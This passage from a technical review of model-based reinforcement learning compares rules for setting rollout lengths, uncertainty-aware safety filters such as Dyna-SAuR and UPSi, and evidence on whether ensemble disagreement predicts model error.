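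This makes sense because the rule compares the threshold with the average disagreement over a whole batch, so it cannot give an easy starting state a longer rollout than a hard one in the same batch. In effect, it produces a schedule like MBPO's without the designer having to write one. The researchers argue that uncertainty is useful for this reason, since the recorded schedule would not exist without an adaptive run. However, they compared it only with constant lengths, and a schedule that rises steadily from 4 steps to 32 might have worked equally well.

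Robot policies trained with the adaptive model showed no clear difference in results from those trained with the model that used constant 32-step rollouts.

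## Safety filters that treat leaving the certain region as a failure

The methods described so far end rollouts early to keep unreliable predictions out of the training data. If MACURA ends a rollout at step 7, the learner gets slightly fewer transitions and relies on its value function to estimate the return from later steps.

A safety check uses a rollout to predict whether an action will lead to a failure, such as a fall. Suppose an action would make a robot fall 12 steps later, but the rollout ends at step 7 because the ensemble members disagree. The rollout ends too early to show the fall, so the designer has to decide how to count unfinished rollouts. If they count as passes, the robot may take the actions whose results the model predicts worst. If they count as failures, the robot also avoids unfamiliar actions that would have been harmless.

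Two methods from 2026, Dyna-SAuR and UPSi, count leaving the certain region as a failure. MOReL's halt state plays a similar role in offline learning, but Dyna-SAuR and UPSi protect an agent that is still collecting data. As new data improve the model, the certain region can grow and the agent can do more.

The check often has to look far ahead. Eisele and colleagues, who introduced Dyna-SAuR, call a state safe if the robot has not failed yet, and viable if some policy could keep it from failing for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. A robot that has stumbled too badly to recover is safe until it hits the ground, but it is not viable. In their walking task, rising above a height limit counts as a failure, and a robot that has jumped too hard cannot prevent this once it is in the air, so a filter has to intervene before take-off.

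### How Dyna-SAuR learns which actions to block

Dyna-SAuR (Dyna-style safety augmented reinforcement learning) trains a control policy to do the task and a filter policy to block dangerous actions. In each state, the filter sets a flat boundary between permitted and blocked actions, and replaces a blocked action with the nearest permitted one. Suppose a cart balancing a pole accepts forces from −1 to 1, and the filter permits only forces of at least 0.2 because the pole is leaning to the right. If the control policy proposes −0.5, the filter changes it to 0.2.

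Training repeats four steps:

1. Train the ensemble on all real data so far.
2. Train a new filter entirely in Infoprop rollouts, until it stops getting better at keeping them going.
3. Train a new control policy with the filter switched on, using model rollouts and 40,000 real steps.
4. Add the real data to the dataset.

The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step that stays in the certain region and avoids failure. Otherwise the rollout ends with a reward of −1/(1 − γ), or −100 when γ is 0.99. A fall and a step into uncertainty therefore receive the same penalty, so the reward doesn't favor the uncertain step over the fall, even though the uncertain step might turn out well. A small penalty for blocking more actions than necessary keeps the filter from becoming too restrictive.

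Dyna-SAuR counts leaving the certain region as a failure, but when a rollout reaches Infoprop's limit on accumulated uncertainty, it cuts the rollout short without a penalty. In reinforcement learning, the critic's estimate normally stands in for the steps missing from a rollout cut short this way.

The filter's discount factor determines how far ahead it looks. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. Eisele and colleagues set this value by hand and did not tune it. On their cart task, values of 0.98 and 0.995, which correspond to 50 and 200 steps, made no significant difference to returns or failures.

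They also prove that a filter with value Q has an expected time to failure of at least log_γ[(1 − (1 − γ)Q)/2] steps, or about 229 steps if Q is 80. A long average time does not rule out early failures, since a filter that failed immediately in 10% of cases and never in the others would also have a value of 80. The bound also uses the filter's true value, which the agent can only estimate with its critic.

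### Fewer failures on two tasks

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In goal-reaching CartPole, a cart must move to a position near the end of its track without hitting the end or letting the pole tilt more than 0.42 radians (24 degrees). In Walker, a two-legged robot must walk while keeping its height and torso angle within limits.

On both CartPole and Walker, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the three methods it was compared with: PPO-Lagrangian, which discourages failures on average; DH-RL, which learns a filter by interacting with the simulator; and Infoprop-Dyna, which has no safety mechanism. No Dyna-SAuR run on CartPole had more than one failure. Among the three safety methods, Dyna-SAuR had the highest returns on CartPole and returns similar to PPO-Lagrangian's on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna had higher returns on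 both tasks, so the gain in safety came with some loss of return.

These counts leave out the initial data, which the researchers collected without safety constraints. CartPole needed 30,000 initial steps and Walker needed 4 million, because the model has to be accurate for a wide range of actions in each state. The comparison is still fair, since the other methods received the same data or the same number of uncounted practice steps. But a designer with a new robot would need existing recordings or a safe way to collect the initial data.

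The certain region grew as intended on CartPole, where the initial data were far from the goal. It grew less on Walker, and returns stagnated. The paper lists exploration in high-dimensional spaces as a limitation.

A large fall in failures also does not establish a bound on the probability of failure. The first five rounds of a CartPole run contain 400 full-length episodes. Even if one fixed filter got through 400 independent episodes without a failure, a true failure rate of up to about 0.75% per episode would be compatible with that record at 95% confidence. Dyna-SAuR replaces its filter every round, so a good record is even weaker evidence about the next filter. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* states that the method gives no rigorous guarantee, because it only approximates a true safety filter from samples.

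### What Dyna-SAuR's safety depends on

Dyna-SAuR's filter can be relied on in the real environment only if three assumptions hold:

- The model is accurate wherever its measured uncertainty is low.
- A flat boundary can separate viable actions from the rest. The theory behind this covers systems in which, for any given state, the effect of the motor commands is linear.
- The filter blocks dangerous actions whichever policy proposes them, although it trains only on actions from the previous control policy with added noise and on pure noise.

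Eisele and colleagues tested the first assumption on CartPole. They took the models from the first five rounds of one run and compared their predictions with the simulator on two grids of 6,561 states, trying 32 actions in each state. Every prediction inside the certain region had an error below 0.01. Predictions were also accurate well outside the region, so the uncertainty threshold was conservative.

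This is good evidence for one-step predictions on a simple system, but each grid varied only two of the four state variables, and the researchers report no such test on Walker. The filter also relies on much longer predictions. If each step could multiply an existing error by up to 1.1, one-step errors of 0.01 could, in the worst case, grow to 0.57 after 20 steps, more than the permitted tilt of 0.42 radians. The low failure count suggests that such growth was rare.

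The experiments test the other two assumptions only indirectly, through the number of failures. The filter worked well on Walker, even though Walker's feet make and break contact with the ground. The researchers leave extending the theory to other kinds of systems for future work.

### How UPSi checks a plan

Dyna-SAuR does its long lookahead during training. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, instead introduce a filter that looks ahead before every real action. When the agent proposes an action, UPSi searches for a plan of N actions that starts as close as possible to the proposal and meets three conditions:

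- Every state the robot could reach during the plan respects the safety limits.
- All of those states, with the planned actions, lie in the certain region.
- After N steps, the robot is in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

The robot executes the first action, and UPSi plans again from the next state. The terminal set allows a check of N steps to cover the steps after N.

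The designer chooses N, and uncertainty does not shorten it. If every plan left the certain region at step 6, UPSi would reject all the plans rather than check only the first five steps.

To find the states the robot could reach, UPSi surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid, called a reachable set, that should contain every possible outcome. For a single state variable, the ellipsoid is an interval, and its half-width r grows at each step according to

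rₙ₊₁ = |F|rₙ + √ε σ + eₙ

Each step multiplies small deviations by a factor F, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which UPSi estimates by combining the ensemble members as Infoprop does. √ε is the largest noise UPSi allows for, in standard deviations, and eₙ covers the error from treating the dynamics as linear. If √ε σ is 0.01 and eₙ is negligible, the half-width after 10 steps is 0.07 for F = 0.9 and 0.16 for F = 1.1. A feedback controller that corrects deviations can reduce F.

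Ensemble disagreement affects only the certainty condition and does not widen these sets. The condition requires Infoprop's gain, averaged over all state variables, to be at least a threshold ξ. The gain is 1 when the ensemble members agree perfectly and gets closer to 0 the more they disagree.

Averaging can hide a problem in a single variable. A drone with 12 state variables could have a gain of 1 for 11 of them and close to 0 for the last. The average would be about 0.92, enough to pass a threshold of 0.9. Infoprop's own stopping rules check each variable separately, so they would be more likely to catch this.

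### The simplified version in the experiments

Frauenknecht and colleagues first tested the reachable sets on Cartpole, using a highly accurate ensemble. They simulated 100,000 trajectories from one starting state, and the predicted sets contained them. But they gave UPSi the true noise bound and smoothness constants, and assumed that the model was in its certain region. The test therefore supports the calculation of the sets, but it doesn't show whether disagreement can identify where the model is accurate.

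The main experiments use a simpler version of UPSi built into MBPO. At each step it adds variances instead of half-widths, which gives much narrower sets. With √ε σ = 0.01 and F = 1, the half-width after nine steps is 0.03 instead of 0.09. It also checks certainty only at the centre of each set, uses no feedback controller and estimates the terminal set from states where earlier searches succeeded. The paper acknowledges that these changes break the formal guarantees.

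When this version finds no valid plan, it follows the rest of the last valid one. If that runs out, it lets the agent's own action through unfiltered, even though it hasn't established that the action is safe. With N = 9, this happens after eight consecutive steps without a new plan.

The researchers compared UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses an ensemble but has no certainty condition. They ran each method eight times on three tasks, and chose UPSi's horizons by grid search. The table shows how often each filter found no valid plan during training, and the range of UPSi's planning times across runs:

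| Task | Horizon N | Threshold ξ | No valid plan, UPSi | No valid plan, XMPSC | UPSi's time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 10 | 0.9 | 0.04% | 0.56% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Cartpole | 15 | 0.7 | 0.75% | 7.15% | 0.27–1.7 s |
| Drone | 9 | 0.9 | 0.42% | 0.65% | 10–26 s |

UPSi broke the safety limits less often than XMPSC, especially on Cartpole and Drone, and earned about the same returns as unfiltered MBPO. The researchers think XMPSC suffered from model exploitation, which the certainty condition is meant to prevent. But they did not test UPSi without that condition, and the two filters differ in other ways. UPSi is far too slow to control a real drone.

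The noise margins in these tests do not guarantee a low probability of failure either. On Pendulum, UPSi keeps each variable about 1.6 standard deviations from its limit. Even if the predictions were exactly right, a plan that only just passed the test at one step would have about a 6% chance of crossing the limit at that step. Replanning may reduce the real risk, but the paper does not estimate by how much.

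### What UPSi's guarantee assumes

The full version of UPSi has a much stronger theoretical claim than Dyna-SAuR. If its assumptions hold and it finds a valid plan at the start, it will always find another, and the robot will never break a limit. The main assumptions are:

| Assumption | Evidence from UPSi's experiments |
|---|---|
| The model's bias is negligible wherever disagreement is low enough | None directly; the Cartpole test takes it for granted |
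| The ensemble never underestimates the noise | Consistent with the Cartpole test, from one starting state |
| The noise has a fixed maximum, and the dynamics are smooth with known constants | True by design in the Cartpole test |
| More data always improve the noise estimates and never shrink the certain region | Not tested |
| A known controller keeps the robot safe in the terminal set | Not tested as a guarantee; the main experiments use an estimated set |

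The proof that a valid plan always exists also requires that replanning never makes the reachable sets wider.

If the first assumption fails, the others cannot make up for it. Infoprop cannot detect an error that all the ensemble members share either. Such an error puts the reachable sets in the wrong place, so UPSi can approve a plan that breaks a limit. Support for this assumption comes mainly from the earlier Infoprop experiments.

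The assumption that the certain region never shrinks matters because UPSi keeps adding states to its terminal set. If retraining made the model less certain about some of them, the filter's plans could end in states that were no longer known to be safe. Assuming smoothness would also be a problem for a walking robot, whose velocity changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground. None of UPSi's three test tasks involves walking.

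## Rollout lengths fixed by design or chosen by measured results

UPSi always checks N steps and uses disagreement only to reject plans. Some prominent world-model agents keep the rollout length fixed and don't use disagreement. Other methods choose the length from measured results, such as prediction errors on real data or the returns agents achieved with different lengths.

### Fixed lengths in Dreamer and TD-MPC2

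By default, DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined trajectories of 15 steps, and TD-MPC2 plans 3 steps ahead. Both can use shorter rollouts than PETS because they have a value function to estimate later rewards, and they rely on it heavily because the rollouts are so short.

Using a fixed default rollout length avoids the need to tune it for each task. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper on DreamerV3, uses the default settings for Minecraft, where training takes so long that extensive tuning would be difficult. Every agent found diamonds within 100 million steps without human data, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The defaults can therefore work on a hard new task, but this result doesn't show that the default rollout length of 15 steps is the best one for Minecraft.

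A successor, Dreamer 4, was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from offline experience, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). It practised entirely inside its world model and did better than agents that only imitated recorded behaviour. The model's 192-frame context is the length of its memory, not of its imagined rollouts. Its dynamics model has 1.6 billion parameters, so an ensemble of five would have 8 billion, and measuring disagreement at this scale would take a lot of compute.

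ELVIS and EfficientTDMPC, both from 2026, also keep a fixed maximum length, although they use disagreement in other ways.

### Why less data calls for a shorter horizon

A fixed rollout length does not adjust to how much data the model has learned from. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why it should. The paper studies small problems where the agent estimates a model by counting what happened after each action, then finds the best policy in that model. The task has its own discount factor, but the agent may plan with a smaller one, γ, which corresponds to a planning horizon of about h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps if γ is 0.9.

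Their argument is about overfitting, not compounding error. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, so (barring ties) the same policy is best whatever the transition probabilities are. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on those probabilities. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 possible policies, and at least 256 of them could be best when γ is close enough to 1. An agent that chooses from so many policies using little data may pick one that only looks good by chance.

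Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the return that the agent loses by planning in its learned model. If the agent has seen the result of every action in every state n times, and rewards lie between 0 and R, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

R(H − h) + 2Rh² √(log(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n))

Here H is the task's own horizon, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be best at the chosen γ. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which shrinks as h grows. The second is the loss from the model's errors, which grows with h and shrinks with more data.

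If we set Π to its largest value, the bound is lowest at h = √(n/(8 log(2SAΠ/δ))), so doubling the best horizon takes four times as much data. With 10 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, the best horizon is about 3 steps for n = 1,000, 10 steps for n = 10,000 and 30 steps for n = 100,000.

The bound is very conservative. In the experiments, the agent had between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten steps, an average of 2.5 to 25 observations for each state and action. With so little data, choosing γ by the bound would give γ = 0. Across 1,000 randomly generated problems, the best γ averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65. It rose with the amount of data but stayed far below the task's discount factor of 0.99.

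The researchers found the same pattern in a planner that had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures. Its best planning depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

They also tested a way to choose γ from the data. The agent splits its transitions into three parts, builds a model from two of them and finds a policy for each candidate γ. It then evaluates these policies in a model built from the third part, repeats the process with each of the other parts held out, and picks the γ with the best average result. This method performed close to the best fixed γ at every dataset size, which no single fixed value did. However, a model built from a small validation set is unreliable and can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

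The amount of data alone can't determine the horizon. Jiang, Singh and Tewari show in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* that even with an accurate model, the loss from a short horizon depends on the task's rewards and dynamics.

### Learning the model's error at each state

Cross-validation gives one horizon for the whole task, although a model may be accurate in some states and wrong in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduces AdaMVE, a form of value expansion that estimates the model's error separately for each state.

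The agent first measures the one-step error W(s, a) on stored real transitions. If the environment and the model are both deterministic, this is just the distance between the predicted and real next states. The agent then trains a network to predict the total error over the next h steps:

E(s, a, h) = W(s, a) + γE(s′, a′, h − 1)

where E is 0 when h is 0. This has the same form as the equation for a value function, with the model's error in place of the reward. The agent can therefore learn multi-step errors from single stored transitions, without collecting long trajectories to test the model.

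Xiao and colleagues prove that the error in an h-step value estimate is at most a constant times this total, E. The constant depends on how sharply the estimated values change between nearby states and is unknown, so a hard threshold on E would be difficult to set. AdaMVE instead averages the estimates for all lengths from 0 to a maximum, with weights proportional to exp(−E/τ) for a τ the designer chooses. If τ is 0.01 and the total errors for lengths 0 to 3 are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the weights are about 0.66, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.004.

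In AdaMVE, length 0 uses no model, so its error is 0 and no other length can have a larger weight. Even with a perfect model, all lengths have equal weight, so the average length is only half the maximum. STEVE can favour a longer rollout when its value functions disagree about the starting state, but AdaMVE has no way to detect errors in the value function.

Measuring a model's errors can reveal a mistake that every member of an ensemble would share. But the agent can measure errors only where it has real data, so its network has to generalise to estimate them in other states. AdaMVE also measures errors on the same stored transitions that train the model, so an overfitted model would look too accurate.

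In one test, an agent had to cross a maze of four rooms using a model that was exact in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. AdaMVE stopped using the model in the fourth room and learned faster than a model-free agent. Value expansion with a fixed rollout length of 5 diverged.

AdaMVE did not beat the baselines while the model was still learning, because its error estimates lagged behind the changing model. The researchers then trained the model only on the half of each batch with the lowest estimated error, so that it specialised in what it could predict well. With this change, AdaMVE beat STEVE and fixed-length value expansion on half-cheetah, a simulated swimmer and two navigation tasks, with five runs each. STEVE's models were trained without this selection, so the comparison doesn't show that measured error is a better signal than ensemble variance.

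### Searching for a schedule

A designer can also tune the length by comparing the returns that different values produce. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) did this for PETS in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Some of their search methods kept the settings constant during a run. Population-based training instead changes them during the run. It trains several agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst ones with copies of the best, whose settings it changes slightly.

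On Hopper, every search method ended up with longer planning horizons late in training. The researchers think this is because the model had become more reliable. There was no such trend on half-cheetah, where one method slowly shortened the horizon.

The tuned agents earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as hand-tuned ones on Hopper, and about 10 times as much on half-cheetah. These gains came from tuning many settings, not just the horizon. On half-cheetah, some agents learned to cartwheel so fast that the simulator broke down.

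The schedules found by population-based training did not transfer reliably, even to new runs of the same task. Zymla and colleagues successfully reused recorded rollout lengths, but only to train a dynamics model, with no policy learning at the same time. When a policy is also learning, a good schedule may depend on how that run develops.

In *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lai, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduce AutoMBPO, which trains a controller to adjust MBPO's settings during a run. The controller adjusts the rollout length, the share of real training data, how often the model is retrained and the number of policy updates. Every 125 real steps on most tasks, it can lengthen rollouts by one step, shorten them by one or leave them unchanged. Its inputs include the amount of real data, the model's held-out error, the critic's loss, the change in the policy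 and the current return. The controller is trained by reinforcement learning, with MBPO's return as its reward.

On Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, the controller lengthened rollouts almost linearly, much like the schedules Janner and colleagues set by hand. On three tasks in another simulator, PyBullet, the researchers did not let the controller change the rollout length because even two-step rollouts had hurt performance in early tests. AutoMBPO beat MBPO on all six tasks, with ten runs each. It kept much of this benefit on almost every task when the controller could adjust only the share of real data, so rollout length was probably not the main source of the gain.

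Lai and colleagues estimate that training the controller for Hopper takes five to six times as long as one MBPO run. The controller learned from 100 runs of 50,000 steps each, or 5 million real steps, which is 50 times the 100,000 in one full MBPO run on Hopper. On Ant, the controller also needed 5 million steps, more than the 3 million SAC used in Janner and colleagues' comparison.

Reusing a controller on other tasks would avoid training a new one for each task. Controllers trained on one PyBullet task outperformed MBPO on the other two, but they did not control the rollout length.

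### A length controller trained in simulation

In *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL*, Bhatia, Thomas and Zilberstein (2022) propose a controller that sets the rollout length k for a Dyna-style agent like the one Holland and colleagues studied. The controller is a deep Q-network (DQN), a model-free learner that estimates the return from each available action. They propose training it on simplified simulations and then using it in the real environment.

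Every 10,000 steps, the controller can increase k by half, halve it or leave it unchanged, up to a maximum of 32. From 8 steps, for example, it can move to 12 or 4. If it lowers k to 0, the agent learns without the model. The controller has five inputs:

- the number of real steps left
- the current k
- the policy's average return
- the model's error in predicting that return
- the model's error in predicting how long an episode lasts

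The error in the return is signed, so the controller can distinguish an optimistic model from a pessimistic one. The controller's reward is the change in the policy's average return since the last decision. Over a whole run, these changes add up to the final return, apart from a constant, so the controller can accept a temporary loss that leads to a better final policy.

Bhatia and colleagues trained one controller for Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and another for Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. Each controller learned from 2,000 complete training runs. To imitate the gap between simulation and reality, the researchers then tested it with stronger gravity and other changes, such as a different goal position for the car and different link lengths for the pendulum. The table shows average scores over 100 test runs, where less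 negative is better:

| Rule for k | Mountain Car | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no model) | −188.9 | −151.3 |
| Fixed at 16 | −166.0 | −142.8 |
| Fixed at 32 | −170.0 | −148.1 |
| Falls from 32 to 0 | −166.7 | −148.0 |
| Rises from 0 to 32 | −168.0 | −144.6 |
| Rises to 32, then falls to 0 | −165.8 | −140.5 |
| Learned controller | −160.0 | −130.7 |

The controller's lead over the best schedule is about three standard errors on Mountain Car and just under two on Acrobot, so the Acrobot result is less certain. The controller tended to lengthen rollouts and then shorten them on Mountain Car, while on Acrobot it mostly kept them short and eventually stopped using the model. The researchers did not test any fixed length between 0 and 16, so a constant short rollout might have done as well as the controller on Acrobot.

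Bhatia and colleagues suggest that shortening rollouts late in training helps because real data are plentiful by then, even though the model is also more accurate. MBPO's schedule instead lengthens rollouts as training proceeds. Results from the simple schedules give little support to this explanation. The schedule that shortened rollouts scored slightly better than the one that lengthened them on Mountain Car and slightly worse on Acrobot, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

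### Costs, and comparisons with disagreement

The methods differ most in how much extra experience they need:

| Method | What sets the length | Extra cost | Varies between states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation (Jiang and colleagues) | Returns in a model built from held-out data | 33 extra plans (11 values of γ, 3 splits) | No |
| AdaMVE (Xiao and colleagues) | One-step errors on stored data | A network that predicts errors | Yes |
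| Automatic search (Zhang and colleagues) | Returns | Many training runs | No |
| AutoMBPO (Lai and colleagues) | Returns and training statistics | 5 to 20 million real steps where it set the length | No |
| DQN controller (Bhatia and colleagues) | Returns and the model's errors | A simulator and 240 to 300 million simulated steps | No |
| MACURA, Infoprop | Ensemble disagreement | Several dynamics models | Yes |

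Methods that need many training runs are practical for a real robot only with a good simulator. The Mini Wheelbot learned to race in 11 minutes, but 100 such runs would take more than 18 hours of driving. Disagreement-based methods can also need extra runs. MACURA, for example, has a scale factor that the designer has to tune for each task.

Returns provide information that ensemble disagreement can't. For example, if longer rollouts make the critic unstable even though the model is accurate, a controller that observes returns can learn to shorten the rollouts.

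Few studies directly compare these methods with rules that stop rollouts on disagreement. Frauenknecht and colleagues compared MACURA with MBPO's schedules, including tuned ones, but none of the studies of learned controllers or automatic search tested a disagreement-based stopping rule. Lai and colleagues mention M2AC but did not include it in their experiments. Xiao and colleagues compared AdaMVE with STEVE, which doesn't stop rollouts. Bhatia and colleagues note that Nguyen, Singh and Tran had little success in 2018 when they tried to end rollouts using the uncertainty of the model and the value function, but did not test that method themselves. A fair comparison would use the same model and learner for every rule and count all the real steps used for tuning.

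## When disagreement does and does not predict rollout error

Every rule that limits rollouts by ensemble disagreement assumes that the model is accurate where the members agree. The members' predictions can show that the model is wrong, but not that it is right. In a deterministic environment,

average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + variance of their predictions

The agent can compute only the variance, and the members' average error is at least that large. The error they share can be large even when the variance is small. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht et al.) assumes that this shared error is negligible in the certain region and that the networks have enough capacity to represent the environment.

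### Evidence that disagreement follows error

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested MACURA's disagreement measure on a pendulum, and their results support the assumption that disagreement is higher where model error is higher. A controller moved the pendulum towards its upright position ten times from the same starting point, so the recorded angles and velocities formed a spiral. They trained an ensemble on these data and evaluated it on a grid covering the whole range of angles and velocities. Because they knew the pendulum's equations, they could compare each member's prediction with the true distribution at every grid point. Error and disagreement were both low near the spiral and higher away from it, so a suitable threshold on disagreement excluded the areas with large errors.

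M2AC's one-versus-rest score was a noisier guide on the same ensemble, so the choice of measure matters even when the model is the same. But the maps show only one-step errors for actions taken by the controller that collected the data. The researchers report no correlation between the maps. They also caution that average uncertainty is a poor guide to rare, very bad predictions, which in their experience strongly affect learning.

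Singh calculated correlations for the four-legged robot model whose disagreement ranked errors well but understated their size. For predictions one step ahead, disagreement and error had a correlation of 0.99 across 20 trajectories. Pooled over all rollouts and forecast depths, the correlation was 0.61. Some of this could arise because difficult episodes have both more error and more disagreement. With the rollout and the depth held constant, the correlation was 0.42. If the relationship is linear, disagreement then accounts for only about 18% of the variation in error.

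Disagreement was therefore better at identifying bad rollouts than at identifying the bad steps within a rollout, and a stopping rule needs to identify the steps.

### Errors that every member shares

Suppose the true rule is s′ = s, and an ensemble has two members that multiply the state by 1.02 and 1.03. Starting from s = 1, they predict about 1.22 and 1.34 after 10 steps. Their mean is too high by 0.28, but each prediction is only 0.06 from the mean. Their variance makes up about 5% of their average squared error, and the squared error of their mean makes up the rest. Adding members with factors between 1.02 and 1.03 would not reveal this error.

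Ensemble members can easily share errors because they usually learn from much the same data with the same type of network. In the robot model that Singh studied, each of the five predictors also shares 89% of its parameters with the others, according to *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026). The predictors use a single memory of earlier steps, so they can disagree only about information that this memory contains.

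One step ahead, before any error could accumulate, the squared error was 174 times what the spread implied, so a typical error was about 13 times the predicted standard deviation. For the audit's own ensembles, which also shared part of their network, the ratio of squared error to what the spread implied was 7.6. Five independently trained models were twice as well calibrated over 100 steps but still far too confident, so sharing a network explains only part of the overconfidence.

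### Models too simple for their task

More data normally makes the ensemble members agree more and predict more accurately. But if the networks are too simple to represent the environment, more data can make them agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the correct output switches between −1 and 1 faster than the networks can represent. Every member will predict about 0, so their disagreement will be close to 0 while their error is about 1.

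Abbas, Sokota and colleagues showed this in *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) with the curve y = x + sin 4x + sin 13x. They trained networks of three sizes on 5,000 points. The largest network fitted the curve, and its ensemble disagreed mainly outside the range of the training data, as it should. The smaller networks could not fit the whole curve, and their ensembles did not reliably signal the errors inside that range. Three other methods for estimating uncertainty from limited data failed in the same way.

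The variance each network predicted for its own output did increase with these errors. A network that cannot fit part of the data can lower its training loss by predicting a larger variance there. Predicted variance is supposed to measure randomness in the environment, but here it also showed where the model was too simple.

The researchers then tested planning on Acrobot, the two-link pendulum task, by adding value expansion to a DQN. Models with 128 or 64 hidden units could speed up learning, while models with 16 or 4 severely damaged it. To limit the damage, they gave less weight to rollout lengths with more accumulated uncertainty:

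| Uncertainty used for the weights | Result with the 4-unit model |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary value expansion) | Much worse than DQN |
| Variance predicted by the network | Learned faster than DQN, with similar final performance |
| Variance between ensemble members | Similar at first, then collapsed |

Abbas and colleagues measured how well two variance estimates correlated with the true error on transitions the agent had stored. During training, the ensemble's variance became less correlated with the error, while the predicted variance became more correlated with it. Combining the two gave the highest correlation throughout. Predicted variance is less reliable in unfamiliar states, as Chua and colleagues warned, so the two signals are useful in different regions of the state space.

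Four hidden units is an extreme case, since MACURA's networks have four layers with 200 or 400 units each. But even a large network has too little capacity in this sense if its output has the wrong form, such as a single Gaussian for a touch sensor whose reading jumps.

MACURA's disagreement measure could make this problem worse, because its score falls when the members predict more noise. This is reasonable if the environment is noisy. But if the members predict noise only because they cannot fit the data, the lower score makes a poor model look more certain.

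### Other reasons an ensemble can help

Ensemble methods often outperform single-model methods, but this does not prove that their uncertainty estimates are good. When Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained MBPO on Humanoid in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks gave much better returns than a single deterministic network, although the two had similar mean squared prediction errors.

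The researchers attribute the difference to the critic. MBPO draws each imagined state from a random ensemble member's predicted distribution, so the critic trains on next states that vary around the average prediction. They argue that this makes the critic smoother, meaning its value estimates change less between nearby states. Model errors then distort the value estimates less. If the predicted state is off by 0.1 and the value changes by 50 per unit of state, the value estimate is off by 5. If the value changes by only 10 per unit, the estimate is off by 1.

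To test this, Zheng and colleagues used a single deterministic network and trained the critic to avoid sharp changes in value near each state. Over eight runs on each of five simulated robots, this method matched or beat the ensemble. On Humanoid, it reached the ensemble's final performance with about 60% as many real steps. Training on Walker took 45 hours, compared with 60 for the ensemble.

MBPO therefore doesn't need an ensemble, at least on these tasks. This doesn't show that disagreement is a poor predictor of error, since MBPO never uses disagreement to stop a rollout. Uncertainty may also contribute to the smoothing. Smoothing the critic on Walker with random noise of a uniform size improved performance only slightly, whereas an ensemble varies its predictions most where its members are uncertain.

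### From one step to many

At each step, MACURA compares the members' predictions from the current imagined state, so its score does not include error from earlier steps. The table gives an example using the two members from earlier. In separate rollouts, each member continues from its own last prediction, while in a shared rollout both continue from the mean of their predictions.

| Model steps | Error of the mean | Each member's distance from the mean, separate rollouts | Each member's distance from the mean, shared rollout |
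|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.028 | 0.0055 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.062 | 0.0062 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.0080 |

The error of the mean is almost the same for both kinds of rollout. Over ten steps of the shared rollout, the error becomes 11 times larger, while disagreement rises by only 25%. A threshold on disagreement would therefore be unlikely to stop the rollout.

The ensemble's spread reflects more of the accumulated error when each member follows its own predictions than when all members share one rollout. The legged-robot model's software uses a shared rollout, and *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* found that separate rollouts closed about 75% of the gap between spread and error on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the squared error had been 10,000 times too large for the spread, this would leave it 10 times too large.

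Lambert and colleagues found that rollout errors level off in stable systems but grow rapidly near instability. The same one-step disagreement can therefore come before a small error in one system and a very large one in another.

Random disturbances add errors that disagreement is not meant to detect. In Lambert and colleagues' linear systems, the effect of each action varied randomly between trajectories, so the model could not learn it. Setting all actions to zero made predictions about 100 times more accurate. If all ensemble members learn the correct average effect of a disturbance, they can agree perfectly and still mispredict each trajectory.

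### Disagreement under unfamiliar actions

Disagreement may also be less useful when the agent behaves differently from the policy that collected its data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested this with five models that predict features of future observations and differ in their random seeds. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 on data from a policy that performed the task and 0.03 on data from random actions.

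A further test varied the starting situation and the later actions separately. Disagreement predicted error less well as either moved away from the training data. The predicted futures also drifted towards the training data and away from what actually happened. A stopping rule based on disagreement could therefore let a rollout run too long, because the ensemble may disagree little about a predicted state that is wrong but resembles the training data.

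Combining disagreement with a score for closeness to the training data improved the ranking of errors, but the paper does not claim that the combined score measures their size.

This matters for reinforcement learning because training is meant to change the policy. MACURA's pendulum maps used the controller that produced the training data, so they show how disagreement works under favourable conditions.

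### Calibrating the spread on real trajectories

A designer can test whether disagreement predicts multi-step error by comparing the two on held-out data:

1. Keep some complete real trajectories out of the training data.
2. Start a rollout from the first state of each one and use the recorded actions.
3. At every step, record the ensemble's spread and the error of its mean prediction.
4. For each step number, calculate how much the spread must be multiplied by to match the typical error.
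5. Use these multipliers to convert spread into expected error in later rollouts.

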